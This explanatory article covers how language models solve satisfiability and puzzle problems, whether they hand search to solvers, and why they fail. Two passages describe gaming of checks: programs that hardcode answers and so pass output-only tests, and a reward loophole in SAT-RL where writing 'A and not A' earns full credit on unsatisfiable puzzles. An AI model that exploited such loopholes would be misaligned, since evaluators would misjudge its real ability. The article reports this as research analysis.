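Errors have more complicated effects in a search. If a model reaches a satisfying assignment by a flawed route, it can still check the assignment against every clause. But if it wrongly rejects the only branch that contains a solution, it may finish the search and declare the formula unsatisfiable, and checking that claim means repeating the search. An accumulation of small errors should therefore often lead models to call satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable. Most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested tended to call unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable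 instead, which suggests that many of their wrong answers didn't come from nearly correct searches.

### Who searches when a model writes a solver

A model that can run code should be able to translate the question into variables and constraints, then use a solver to find values that satisfy them. K-Dense's solver took about a quarter of a second for hard random formulas with 100 variables, while most of GPT-5's runs timed out at 50 variables.

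*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the work really divides this way. The researchers tested three open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B, which they chose because the models' full reasoning is visible. Commercial models such as Claude and GPT-5 return at most a summary. Each model was given 100 problems from each of four sets: zebra puzzles, calendar scheduling, planning a day of meetings across a city, and rearranging blocks. The model had to write a program to solve each problem rather than solve the problem itself.

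Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy have to sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann somewhere to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Defining a variable for each person's chair is translation, while trying Ann in chair 1, then Bob in chair 2 and Cy in chair 3, is search. In 85% of 2,000 responses, the model did some search in its reasoning before writing the program. Search took up 24% of all reasoning tokens and produced a complete answer in 77% of responses.

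The program then usually did the search again. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, only 163 used decisions from the reasoning, and 47 just printed the answer. Another model sorted the programs into the types in the table, and its labels agreed well with human labels in spot checks. The last column covers cases where the answer in the reasoning was wrong and could be compared.

| Type of program | What it does in the seating example | Programs | Correct although the reasoning was wrong |
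|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3" | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | Puts Ann in chair 1 and searches for the rest | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | Searches in an order that favours the known answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | Searches under all the constraints | 1,628 | About 27 of 84 |

A hardcoded program passes an ordinary test whenever the reasoning was right, and all 26 such programs passed. A benchmark that checks only the output would therefore count searches the solver never ran. Independent programs are safer, but 37 of the 84 still printed the same wrong answer as the reasoning, probably because the model misread a constraint and wrote the misreading into the program too.

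The amount of search in the text had no clear effect on accuracy. To test whether search was needed, Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and places in the scheduling and meeting problems with placeholders that the program could fill in only when it ran, so the model could no longer work out the answer beforehand. Tokens used for search fell by 97%, and accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves reduced the share of text devoted to search by only about a quarter.

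These results separate the ability to search from the ability to state a problem correctly, which a single score mixes together. For these problems, a model that can use a solver needs the second ability but doesn't have to search well. Even with a solver, accuracy can fall as problems get larger. Program accuracy on zebra puzzles fell from 90% on the smallest third to 78% on the largest, although solvers handle such puzzles easily. Some programs crashed, and others presumably left out or misstated a clue.

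Copying errors alone could lead to wrong answers on larger inputs. If a model copies each literal correctly 99.9% of the time, it has a 57% chance of passing a 3-SAT formula with 50 variables and 560 literals to the solver without error. In the formula pairs from Zhang and colleagues, a single wrong literal can reverse the answer. The program could avoid these copying errors by reading the formula from a file.

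The programming language also affects how much of the search the model does itself. In Python, the model has to design the search, but for the constraint solver Z3 it only has to specify what counts as a solution. On the meeting problems, search took up 38% of the reasoning when the models wrote Python and less than 20% when they wrote for Z3.

### Training a model to hand over the search

Developers can also train models to use solvers well. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) first fine-tuned models on 1,260 examples, each with a problem, a solver program and an answer. One problem is to count the ways a factory can pack 50 widgets into boxes of four and six. The program encodes this as 4x + 6y = 50, with x and y non-negative, and the solver finds four pairs: (2, 7), (5, 5), (8, 3) and (11, 1).

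The models then trained on yes-or-no puzzles made from SAT formulas, and could call solvers as often as they needed. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost slightly more than 1, so guessing lost points on average. Models earned small bonuses for a readable answer and a program that ran. They earned another point if their formula was logically equivalent to the original, meaning that both were true under exactly the same assignments. Sun and Meel report substantial improvements on puzzles like those in training and on other kinds.

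Rewarding the formula as well as the answer should discourage programs that only print a guess. But if the original puzzle has no solution, a model can earn the full reward with "A and not A", without encoding any of the clues. This works because no assignment makes an unsatisfiable formula true, so all such formulas are logically equivalent. The check is much stricter for satisfiable puzzles, where the model's formula must have exactly the same solutions as the original.

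Tools can help a model without doing the search for it. Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a text interface for a benchmark based on *Baba Is You*, a game in which the player pushes words around to change the rules. Models enter moves with a command, and the game software applies each move and keeps track of the board. The model still has to choose the moves, but it can try something and see what happens, so losing track of the position is less of a problem than in a puzzle it has to solve without such software.

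A language model can propose answers to crossword clues while other software fits them into the grid. *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (2024) explains that traditional crossword programs divide the work in the same way. That study combined a language model with a search strategy, so a grid filled in this way isn't evidence that the model did the fitting.

### What each explanation predicts

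Researchers have proposed several reasons for failures on search problems, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The search is hard | With inputs of equal length, harder searches lead to lower accuracy or longer reasoning |
| Slips add up | Accuracy falls with the number of steps even when no choices are needed, and checking each step helps |
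| The token limit is too low | Failures start where the text stops fitting, and a larger budget removes them |
| The model stops early | Failed attempts leave much of the budget unused |
| The wording or notation misleads the model | Accuracy changes when the names or order change but the problem doesn't |

The way a formula was written greatly affected one model's accuracy. Verma tested Llama 3.3 on five formulas, each stating that every pigeon in a group can have its own hole when there is one fewer hole than pigeons. The model correctly called all five unsatisfiable. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which doesn't change the logic, the model's accuracy fell to 7%. It had apparently recognised the standard way of writing the problem. Llama 4 did badly on both versions, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

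Token limits caused some failures. Most of GPT-5's runs on 50 variables ended in timeouts. On dense random formulas, Nemotron used up its 16,384 tokens in all 28 runs that gave a verdict, and only one verdict was right. But the limit doesn't explain why Nemotron needed so much text. Glucose needs very few steps for these formulas, so a difficult search can't be the reason unless the model was searching very inefficiently.

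*The Illusion of Thinking* reported the opposite pattern: models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. Raising the token limit wouldn't help a model that stops before reaching it. Training may have steered the models away from very long answers because such answers seldom succeed, or the models may have treated a complete list of moves as pointless. Asking for a single late move in the Tower of Hanoi, which a model can work out in a few lines, is one way to test whether the models can't solve the puzzle or just don't write out the full solution.

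The effect of difficulty is the hardest to isolate, because harder problems are usually longer too. But a problem written in English sentences can be made harder while hardly getting longer. "Every artist is a writer" corresponds to a clause with two literals, "not artist or writer", and "Every artist who is not a musician is a writer" corresponds to one with three. In *Natural Language Satisfiability*, Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025) built sets of such sentences and asked models whether all the sentences in a set could be true together. With only the simpler sentences, the problem has a fast algorithm, and adding the "who is not" clauses makes it NP-complete. They chose sets near the phase transition so that a model can't score well by always giving the same answer.

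Some researchers blame the transformer architecture itself for failures on search problems. The limits on depth support this view for answers given in a single pass, if the usual conjectures hold. The case is much weaker for written reasoning, since the transformer that Pan and colleagues built by hand correctly answered all its test formulas, which had up to 20 variables. Verma's study compared only transformers that write one token at a time, so it can't show whether another design would do better. But it found that models with the same basic design can fail on different formulas, which a shared architectural limit can't explain by itself.
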